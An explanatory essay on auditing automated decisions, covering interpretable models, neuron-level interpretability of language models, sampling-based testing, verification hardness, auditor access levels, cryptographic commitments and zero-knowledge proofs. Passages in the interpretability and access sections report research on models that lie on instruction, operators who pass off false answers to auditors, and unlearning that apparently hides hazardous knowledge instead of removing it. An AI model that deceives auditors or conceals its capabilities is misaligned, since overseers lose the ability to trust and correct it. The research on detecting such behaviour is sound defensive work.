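Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that operators should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that an explanation that matched its model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, its readers do not know which cases it gets wrong.

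She then argues that operators usually have no need to accept this. For structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age and past offences, she finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Her main example is a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for three groups and no arrest for everyone else:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
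- anyone with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found the list by searching for the one with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces misclassification by at least one percentage point. Searches like this are hard for a computer, since the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best list for these data in under a minute.

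A short list makes clerical errors less likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. A judge can also see at once that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about machine learning than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, according to Rudin, its formula would probably be readable if the company published it. The example shows that a short public rule can match a long secret one, but not that it can match the best complex model. For that claim, she relies on other studies of reoffending, in which readable and standard machine learning methods were about equally accurate.

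Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stronger would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker law would suit an auditor well, because it would provide accuracy figures to check when an organisation claims that only an opaque model will do.

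### The price in accuracy

Most of the recent comparisons find that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy, at least for data in tables. Rudin calls the idea that accuracy must be traded for interpretability a myth. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the conventional view that more accurate models tend to be harder to interpret.

Some of the oldest evidence that simple models can perform as well as complex ones comes from credit scoring. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes how Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the American company Fair Isaac, tried many ways of making the models more complex and saw no gain. Models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for situations like this, in which many different models fit the same data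 about equally well. The effect gives a reason to expect that a simple model will be among them. More recent experiments with Fair Isaac's data also found no trade-off between simplicity and performance.

Other studies do find that readable models are less accurate. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 classification tasks from drug research and found that the opaque ones were more accurate, but that the loss of accuracy from using a readable one was limited. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compared a more inspectable model with a leading opaque one on 55 datasets. The opaque model was right 83.33 per cent of the time and the inspectable one 82.87 per cent, a difference of 46 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The difference between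 the two models' overall rankings was not statistically significant.

Selbæk and Hammer found a slightly larger gap. Their readable model adds up one curve for each input, so a person can read any input's effect from a graph. If the task were lending, it would rank a borrower who repays above one who doesn't in 900 out of 1,000 random pairs, while the complex models would do so in 917. Predictions rebuilt from SHAP would do so in 895. Selbæk and Hammer think this is some evidence against Rudin's position, because an operator can keep the more accurate model and still show people nearly everything the readable one would show.

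An auditor should be wary of that bargain. Selbæk and Hammer point out that the complex models differ from the readable one in how inputs work in combination, and that explanations that add up separate effects cannot convey this. The operator would be keeping the complex model for the part that its explanations leave out. In the lender's case, that part is the bonus of 0.3 that nobody chose.

A particular operator also cannot decide what to do from an average over many datasets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes/no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not show which would do well. A lender that tried one decision tree and found it inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs an opaque model. Trying several readable methods takes time, and those that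 keep their rules shortest were significantly slower to train. Rudin would add that a readable model can help its makers find errors in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and her team gained more from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

If requiring an interpretable model still reduces accuracy, someone has to decide whether the loss is acceptable. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes the philosopher Alex John London's argument that accuracy should come first in medicine because patients are the ones harmed by a less accurate diagnosis. In a study with citizens' juries, participants were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Someone refused a loan might prefer interpretability, especially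 if the extra accuracy mostly benefits the lender.

Either of Rudin's laws would also need a definition of a readable model, and *No silver bullet* argues that no rigorous definition exists. The inspectable model in the comparison on 55 datasets shows how heavily it relied on each past example, but it uses a learned network to measure how similar the examples are. An applicant might learn that she resembles 40 people who defaulted, but not how she resembles them. A lawmaker could instead require that a trained clerk be able to recalculate any decision by hand. The lender's scorecard and Rudin's rule list would pass this test, but the inspectable model would not.

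### Neurons in large language models

Nobody can replace a large language model with a three-rule list, so researchers try to interpret the model itself. Its neurons work much like those in Burrell's digit reader. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the mixtures, which gave auditors another model to check.

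In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

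Two studies in November supported the general idea. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and gave them to a second model, which could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This was a fairly easy test, because the alternative passages were random text. Cammarata is also one of the co-authors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the word "John", which explains why it responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

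*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. The November studies partly answer Potts but do less to answer Hilton, because reading one neuron is very different from following a decision. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active to predict text almost as well as before. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the largest needed about 286,000. At one description per second, an auditor would need more than three days to read about the neurons the largest model needs for a single token.

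Neurons are more useful to an auditor who knows what to look for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing a retrained model's neurons with the original's helped an auditor find behaviour that the retraining had hidden. It also reports that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to conceal the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor of a bank's language model might look for neurons that respond to nationality, switch them off, and see whether any loan decisions change.

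This requires white-box access, which operators seldom give to outsiders. Finding a neuron for nationality would show that the model can represent nationality, but the auditor would have to switch the neuron off and see the decision change to show that nationality affected it. If the decision stayed the same, the bank's model could still have used nationality. Shone and Dunlap found that models usually spread a fact across many neurons, so the auditor may have switched off too few.

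## Testing and what it can show

An auditor who cannot follow a decision through a network's neurons can still use the methods programmers use on ordinary software. Kroll and colleagues divide these into static methods, which examine a program's code without running it, and dynamic methods, which run it. With dynamic methods, the auditor either watches the system handle its usual cases or submits inputs of their own choosing.

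### Reading the code

Code shows where a program changes its behaviour. Most programs contain conditional statements, such as "if this is true, do one thing; otherwise do another". If the invented lender's program compares each score with 0.5 and does nothing else with it, an auditor who reads that line knows that scores of 0.51 and 0.89 lead to the same decision. A line that approved anyone on a secret list would be just as easy to understand, once the auditor had found it.

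Finding one bad line in a large program is hard, as the Heartbleed flaw showed. In 2011 a German doctoral student submitted code to OpenSSL, a free encryption package that many websites use. The code contained a common type of mistake that let attackers read passwords, encryption keys and other private data from a website's memory. The project's reviewers missed the mistake, and it stayed in the official version for two years, even though anyone could read the code. About two-thirds of websites were vulnerable. Kroll and colleagues add that even the best commercial tools for finding this type of error missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they searched for.

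Four people maintained OpenSSL on less than $1 million a year, according to *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* (2014), a Scientific American essay by Edward Felten and Joshua Kroll, who also co-wrote "Accountable Algorithms". Felten and Kroll thought that spending another million or two on a security audit might well have prevented the Heartbleed flaw. Heartbleed is therefore better evidence against relying on volunteers to read published code than against paying experts to do it.

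Paid experts also miss problems, especially ones that someone has hidden. Kroll and colleagues mention a "back door", a secret way in for an attacker, that went unnoticed for years in Juniper's security products despite considerable expert review. Even a careful reader can misunderstand code, because programs use shared libraries and a new version of a library can change what an unaltered line does.

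### Watching the system and reading its logs

Observation avoids these problems because it shows what the system did. The auditor can watch decisions as they happen or read about them later in a log, a file in which the program records its actions. Kroll and colleagues think log analysis is perhaps the most common way to check how software works.

A log covers only the cases that came up. If nobody over 80 has applied for a loan, the log can't show how the lender would treat such an applicant. A log also contains only what the programmers decided to record. Heartbleed attacks would have left no trace in most websites' logs, so nobody could be sure how many there had been. Logs are ordinary files, so an intruder or a dishonest operator can rewrite them undetected unless they are tamper-evident.

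Even a complete and accurate log may not show why groups fared differently. If women received fewer loans than men, the lender's model may have used their sex, or the women who applied may have had lower incomes. An auditor who can choose the inputs can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results.

### An experiment on job advertisements

Datta, Tschantz and Datta applied this idea to Google's advertising in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014). In May 2014 their program ran 1,000 simulated web users. It set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to male for half of them and female for the rest, sent them all to the same 100 employment websites, and collected the advertisements they saw on the *Times of India* site. Advertisements from a career coaching service for jobs paying more than $200,000 a year appeared 1,852 times to the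 male group and 318 times to the female group.

To check that this was not luck, Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the advertisements that 900 of the users had seen. It predicted the gender setting of the other 100 with 93 per cent accuracy. They then shuffled the gender labels a million times, and chance alone almost never produced such a good result. Since the program treated the two groups alike in every other respect, the gender setting must have caused the difference in advertisements.

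The experiment could not show how the setting had this effect. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its advertisements to men, or targeted a trait correlated with being male. Google's software might have learned that men were more likely to click. Datta and colleagues would blame different parties in each case, and they point out that Google and the advertiser each had enough information to check on the other. Kroll and colleagues cite the study as an example of how little a black-box test reveals about causes. They note that a program may treat two similar people differently because a programmer wrote a special rule for one of them, because they fall into different categories, or because its decision rule is sensitive to small changes.

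A black-box test also shows only how the system behaved at the time of the test. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the two coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170 in May. All 48 went to the male group, but the overall difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps the advertiser had cut its spending, and a longer experiment might have found the same pattern. The July result is therefore weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

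Another of their experiments shows that such tests can help check what an operator discloses. Simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse saw advertisements for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, while a control group never saw them. Yet the Ad Settings page, where Google displayed the interests it had inferred, listed none for these users. Datta and colleagues suspected that the centre was advertising to people who had visited its website. Whatever the reason, the page left out something that affected the advertisements, and outsiders could prove this without seeing Google's code.

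### How many cases to test

The invented lender asks two yes/no questions, so an auditor can learn its whole rule from four test applications. A lender that asked thirty such questions could receive 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, different applications. At 1,000 tests a second, an auditor would need about 12 days to try them all. With forty questions, testing them all would take almost 35 years.

Auditors usually have to test a sample of cases. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one application in 100,000. Each random test has a 99.999 per cent chance of missing the fault, so the chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault, the auditor would need about 300,000 tests.

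Drug researchers face the same difficulty with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes their "rule of 3", under which, if none of *n* patients has a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*. If the risk were that high, *n* patients would all escape the side effect only about 5 per cent of the time. After 10,000 tests without a wrongful refusal, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model wrongly refuses no more than about 3 applicants in 10,000. At that rate, a lender with a million applicants would wrongly refuse about 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect. The same question applies to tests of models, since an auditor who never checks whether refusals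 were right will record no failures.

The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. If the auditor picks answers to the thirty questions by tossing a coin, most of the resulting applicants will be unlike anyone who wants a loan. A system may also behave differently when someone examines it, as Volkswagen's engine software did during emissions tests.

Sampling works much better for differences between groups. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates of two groups, the number of cases an auditor needs from each group is about

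*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For approval rates of 50 and 45 per cent, the formula gives about 1,560 cases per group. For rates of 50 and 49 per cent, it gives about 39,200. Larger differences require far fewer cases. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used the formula to plan a comparison between two kinds of medicine seller, with expected failure rates of 12.3 and 28.2 per cent, and needed 97 samples from each kind.

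With 3,120 applications, an auditor would probably detect that a lender approves women five percentage points less often than men, because every application helps to estimate the approval rates. Even 10,000 applications would probably not reveal a fault that affects one applicant in 100,000, because the sample would probably not include anyone affected. Detecting a five-point difference does not establish whether it is unlawful or unfair.

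Reading the code can reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. If the code shows that a program treats all incomes above a certain level alike, one test covers all of them, which is why Kroll and colleagues recommend combining static analysis of the code with dynamic testing. Reading the code helps less with a neural network, where any change in income may change the score. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model's owner does most of the calculation. To check a gap of size *g*, the auditor must still collect on the order of 1/*g*² records but runs the model on only about 1/*g* of them. For a gap of 0.05, that means 20 runs for every 400 records, before allowing for the desired level of certainty.

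Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict rare failures using more information than a count of passes and failures. A language model can answer the same request in different ways, so they estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, even if that likelihood is tiny. The highest likelihoods rise predictably as the number of requests grows. From this trend they could forecast failures at up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This improves on the rule of 3, but it relies on the trend continuing, so the method could still miss a fault triggered by one peculiar request.

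### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that any analysis of an existing program is "inherently and fundamentally incomplete". They conclude that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. They support this with a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior, as opposed to its code, has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or none do.

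The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a loan program ever approves anyone. For any program A, we could write a loan program that runs A, ignores its result, and then approves the applicant. This loan program approves someone only if A finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible. The same argument works for other properties of a program's behaviour.

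The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an auditor usually has only one program to examine, so the theorem does not support such a broad conclusion. Four tests reveal everything about the invented lender's decisions, although nobody designed its model for auditing. Kroll and colleagues partly concede that testing can work, saying that it can establish particular facts about restricted classes of programs.

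A trained network's calculation always ends after a fixed number of steps, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so an auditor could in principle run the network on every input and know for certain whether it ever breaks a rule. But with 100 yes/no inputs, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests a second.

A cleverer search might avoid trying every input, but it cannot be fast on all networks unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. An auditor might ask whether any permissible application from someone with a spotless repayment record could score below 0.5. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), questions of this type are NP-complete, meaning that a computer can quickly confirm an example once someone has found it, but every known method of finding one takes impractically long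 in some cases. The problem remains hard even for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) found that it is similarly hard to prove that a network with one hidden layer and one output, such as a credit score, never exceeds a given limit. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that when a network's numbers are rounded to save memory, some checks belong to a class of problems that experts think is harder still.

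Simpler models are much easier to check. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that if a network's units only add up weighted inputs, checking it becomes a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. An ordinary points scorecard works this way, which adds to Rudin's case for readable models.

Like Rice's theorem, the hardness results describe the worst case and don't show that a particular lender's network can't be checked. Researchers regularly build tools to check networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which eight teams tested their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems.

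Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if a system keeps feeding a network's output back in as its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks only four units wide can carry out any computation when run in this kind of loop, while checking a single pass through such a network is NP-complete. A credit score comes from a single pass. An AI agent that runs until it marks its task complete is closer to the loop, though its operator can limit the number of steps.

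Despite this criticism, Kroll and colleagues are still right to advise designing systems with auditing in mind, but for a different reason. Such a design can turn a check that would take trillions of years into one that takes minutes.

### What each level of access adds

An auditor's choice of methods depends on what the operator makes available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguished several levels of access, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still largely uses. Casper, Ezell and colleagues included source code in documentary access, which they called "outside-the-box". Kroll and colleagues treated reading the code as part of white-box testing, and the table does the same.

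| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chosen inputs and the resulting outputs | Approval and error rates, and the effect of changing an input |
| Grey-box | Also some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | Code, weights and all intermediate values, with permission to retrain the model | Rare failures, and abilities that the model does not normally display |
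| Documentary | Training data, design records and the operator's own test results | What the operator tried to predict, from which data, and which faults it knew about |

White-box access helps an auditor find rare failures that random tests miss. The auditor can calculate how a small change in each input would move the score, make the change that moves it furthest towards a failure, and repeat. Casper and colleagues say that such searches find unusual failures more efficiently and reliably than black-box methods. Documents can reveal facts that testing cannot, such as which target the makers of the hospital score chose.

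*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Such access gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any type of model and exposes less of the operator's confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that most outside evaluations of AI models still had only black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that limits on the number of queries can prevent even these evaluations from producing statistically significant results. If a lender allowed 100 test applications a day, the comparison of men and women would take a month.

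*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" specifically for someone who has a system's logs, instructions and records of its actions but none of the model's internals. A bank that uses another company's model is typically in this position. Such records can help an auditor reconstruct an incident, but they don't show how the model calculated its answer.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to a model helps auditors. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the networks' size, what they could see of the model and how many queries they could make. The value of access depended heavily on the question the auditor had to answer.

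In one task, the artificial auditors estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the difference can be calculated from outputs alone. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates should therefore ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

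Access to internals mattered more for detecting lies by language models. The artificial auditors had to distinguish honest replies from those in which a model had lied on instruction. Given one of each, an auditor with no access to the model's internal layers picked out the lie about 90 per cent of the time after training on 3,000 examples. An auditor with access to one layer reached 92 per cent after 100 examples and 98 per cent after 3,000. But when Goyal and colleagues tested auditors with full access on kinds of lie that were not in their training examples, average performance fell from 99 to 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A real auditor seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the lower figure is the better guide to performance in practice.

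In this task, a dishonest operator sometimes ran its model on a different case from the one the auditor had submitted and passed off the result as the answer. When the artificial auditors saw only a yes or no, they did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries they made. When they could also see the raw score and all the internal layers, they told false answers from honest ones about 69 per cent of the time, averaged over the settings tested. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, and Goyal and colleagues note that better methods might achieve more with the same access. They expect an operator to find it harder to fake many layers of internal values than a single yes or no, but an auditor would need a capable program and many samples to catch one that tried.

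## Procedural regularity and how it can be proved

Testing alone rarely catches an operator that gives an auditor false answers. Kroll and colleagues propose changing the system rather than the test, so that it produces evidence about every decision. Outsiders can use this evidence to check whether a decision followed the rule, even if they never see the rule itself.

The first thing they want operators to prove is procedural regularity. The idea comes from American law. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that a woman had received due process because general laws governed her rights, and not laws "made to affect her individually". Kroll and colleagues turn this principle into four assurances about software:

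- The operator used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed the whole rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew who the decision subjects would be.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If the rule needs random numbers, no interested party controls them.

A rule can single someone out without naming her, so it matters when the rule is fixed. In a postcode with 24 residents, one person on average has any given combination of gender and birth month. A tax agency could add risk points for one such combination in that postcode and still say it applied the same rule to everybody. Requiring the agency to fix the rule before any returns arrive makes this harder but not impossible, because most taxpayers live where they lived the year before.

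### Proving what a program will always do

Software verification is a set of techniques for proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, whatever inputs it receives. Suppose the invented lender's program ends with an instruction to approve the application if the score is at least the cut-off and refuse it otherwise. A regulator wants a guarantee that the program never approves a score below the cut-off. The program can approve an application only through this instruction, which requires a score at or above the cut-off, so it can never approve a lower one. This proof covers every possible applicant, and it would be just as short for a lender that asks forty questions, even though there would be too many possible applications to test.

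Real programs have thousands of branches, so programmers use software to build and check the proofs. They can annotate existing code with statements about what must be true at each point and prove that every step preserves them. They can also use a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) that guarantees the property in everything it translates. Or they can write the program and its proof together in a tool such as Coq. Kroll and colleagues report that researchers had verified entire operating systems and that the aviation industry had adopted these methods, while makers of cars and medical devices had hardly done so.

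With such a proof, an auditor can run a small checking program instead of testing for the property. A court can rely on a body it trusts to check the proof and digitally sign the verified version. The refused applicant gains little so far, because she doesn't know whether the lender runs that version.

Verification checks whether a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. If the lender's board chose a cut-off of 0.5 and someone wrote 0.6 in the specification, a fully verified program would refuse people the board meant to approve.

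The work was also expensive. In 2017 Kroll and colleagues expected the cost of fully verified software to "drop precipitously in the coming decades" and most of the software industry to adopt it. Less than ten years later, it is too early to judge that forecast. Cryptography already uses verified code. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, gives formally verified arithmetic as one reason for now recommending a family of American standards. This is evidence of adoption but not of lower costs, and arithmetic is a favourable case because everyone agrees on the right answers. There is no agreed specification of a good lending policy. Even if proofs cost nothing, someone would still have to specify exactly what the lender's program should do, and the regulator would have to read that specification.

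### Sealing the rule in advance

The lender could show that it fixed its rule in January by leaving a printout in an envelope with a notary. A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose with a short string of characters that the lender can publish anywhere.

Proofs of procedural regularity usually rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, an American standard, produces 64 characters. The hash of the single character "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "0" begins 5feceb66. Changing one character anywhere in a file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string except by guessing.

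A hashed value is easy to guess when there are few possibilities. If the lender recorded approvals as 1 and refusals as 0 and published the plain hashes, anyone could hash both digits and learn every decision. To prevent this, the lender hashes the file together with a long random number, called the opening key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

The commitment is hiding, meaning that readers cannot learn anything about the file from the published string. It is also binding, meaning that the lender cannot later produce a different file that matches, because that would require two combinations of file and key with the same hash. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second.

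Suppose the lender seals its scorecard and cut-off on 2 January and publishes the resulting string in a newspaper. In June it refuses an applicant, who sues because she thinks it changed the rule to exclude her. The court can order the lender to hand over the file and the opening key, then hash them itself and compare the result with the published string. If they match, the rule existed in that form before she applied. An auditor can make the same check without a lawsuit, and will notice if the lender has replaced a discriminatory rule with a neutral one. Although the applicant cannot read the rule, she can check whether the string on her refusal letter matches the one in the newspaper.

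A dishonest lender could seal a file of gibberish or claim to have lost the key. The court would know that the lender had misbehaved but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might then assume the missing file would have counted against the lender, as American courts may when a party destroys evidence. The lender could also publish commitments to twenty different rules and later open the most convenient one, so an overseer should accept only one commitment for each period.

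### Proving that a secret rule gave the result

The applicant still doesn't know whether the lender applied the sealed rule to her. Kroll and colleagues would have the lender make three commitments:

- *A* seals the policy, here the scorecard and the cut-off.
- *B* seals the input, here her answers: no high income, a long residence.
- *C* seals the outcome, here a refusal.

The lender then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that

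policy(input) = outcome

for the contents of these three commitments. The proof convinces her that the equation holds and reveals nothing else about what the commitments contain.

It is possible to prove something about sealed files without opening them. One classic method uses a puzzle in which someone has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. She wants to convince a checker of this without revealing her colouring.

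1. She swaps the three colours at random, for example turning everything red to blue, blue to green and green to red. She then seals the colour of each region in its own commitment.
2. The checker picks any border on the map.
3. She opens the commitments for the regions on either side, and the checker confirms that their colours differ.
4. They start again with a new random swap.

In each round, the checker sees only two different colours, and because the prover swaps the colours again before every round, the checker learns nothing about how she coloured the map. But if the prover has no valid colouring, at least one border will have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, she would escape detection in a single round at most 99 per cent of the time. Her chance of escaping detection in all of 2,000 rounds would be at most about two in a billion.

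Computer scientists can translate a statement about a calculation, such as "this program turns this input into this output", into a map of this kind. The lender can colour the map only if it has a policy that produces the outcome from the input, and all three match the commitments. Playing thousands of rounds would be far too slow for real software, but modern methods are more compact. The lender can also use a hash function to choose the challenges instead of a live checker, and so publish a single proof that anyone can check later.

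The applicant should receive the opening keys for *B* and *C* along with the proof, because the lender can give a valid proof about the wrong data. If a clerk had recorded a high income as a low one, she would find the error by opening *B*. She can also confirm that *A* is the string from the newspaper and check the proof with a program, though she will probably have to trust someone else to write it. She then knows that her refusal follows from the rule the lender fixed in January, without learning the cut-off. The lender has proved only that the sealed rule gives this result, not that it ran its software in her case, but for her purposes the two are equivalent.

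She still doesn't know why the rule led to her refusal. The law may require the lender to explain that separately.

An auditor can now look for favours that refused applicants could not detect. If the lender waived its cut-off for a director's friend, it cannot produce a valid proof for that loan from the friend's true answers. Someone still has to check that every loan in the lender's accounts has a proof, and compare some of the borrowers' answers with their payslips.

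A court could use the same method in disputes about which version of a program an authority used. Many American jurisdictions require certification of voting software before an election, but officials have sometimes installed uncertified updates to fix bugs or add functions. One lawsuit concerned updates made in Ohio just before the 2012 presidential election. Kroll and colleagues point out that with commitments and proofs, people could check afterwards that the certified version was in use. They acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and that anyone who demands this level of accountability should take this into account. The inefficiency is a particular problem for large learned models.

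### Random numbers that nobody chose

Some good rules use chance. A tax agency may audit a few returns at random so that no evader can feel safe, and a city may draw lots among equally deserving applicants for flats. A proof that policy(input) = outcome can cover such a rule only if the recorded input includes the random numbers.

Recording the seed is enough to reproduce the lottery, because the seed determines every other random number. But it also determines the winners, so the housing director could have got the nephew a flat by choosing the right seed.

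Every source of seeds has weaknesses. Dice rolled in public may be weighted. Someone can freeze chosen lottery balls beforehand and then pick them out by touch. An employee of the association that ran Hot Lotto, an American lottery, received a ten-year sentence in 2015 after installing software on the computer that controlled the draw and using the information it gathered to buy winning tickets. An honest draw can fail too. In 1969 the United States chose men for military service by drawing birthdays, and statisticians later showed that the draw had favoured some months.

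Kroll and colleagues therefore think that mixing several sources may be best. In a simple version, the city, a tenants' association and a ball machine each supply one digit, and the last digit of the sum is the seed. If they supply 7, 4 and 9, the sum is 20 and the seed is 0. The seed is random as long as at least one of the three digits is random and nobody can choose a digit in response to the others. If the city could wait until it had heard the 4 and the 9, for example, it could get a seed of 5 by announcing a 2. Everyone who chooses a digit should therefore publish a commitment to it first and open it only when all the commitments are in. A participant who dislikes the result may still refuse to open their commitment, so there needs to be a rule for that case beforehand.

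For decisions about individuals, the inputs used to generate random numbers can include a value from a trusted outsider, a value the operator committed to long before, and a number the decision subject writes on her form. Kroll and colleagues add an identifier the operator cannot alter, such as a social security number. Without one, an operator might calculate the random numbers in advance and rearrange the applications so that its favourites received the winning numbers.

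An applicant for a flat who wrote a random number on her form now has some protection even if everyone else conspired, provided they committed to their values before seeing hers. An auditor can rerun the draw from the recorded seed and get the same winners. If the nephew wins, a court can have the city open its commitments and check where each input came from.

### The seeds of the American elliptic curves

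Publishing a seed makes a result reproducible but does not show where the seed came from. Some of the world's most widely used cryptography had this problem for 26 years. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for use in digital signatures. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the form of the main ones:

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

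As far as anyone knows, nearly every value of *b* is safe, but in principle someone could choose one with a hidden weakness. To guard against this, the standard derived *b* from the hash of a published seed, so nobody could choose *b* directly. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying how it had chosen them. If it knew of a rare weakness, it could have hashed one seed after another until one produced a weak curve, much as the housing director might try seeds until one favored the nephew.

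People had some reason for suspicion because, as Cook notes, the NSA had put a back door into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The best available account of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who remembered hashing a joke. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Solinas thought it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but could not recall the details, and nobody could find the phrase.

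In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator, drand48, and not to a phrase. The NSA had started the generator from the computer's clock. The seed of the curve P-256, for example, dates from 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a new version of the procedure and confirmed the result.

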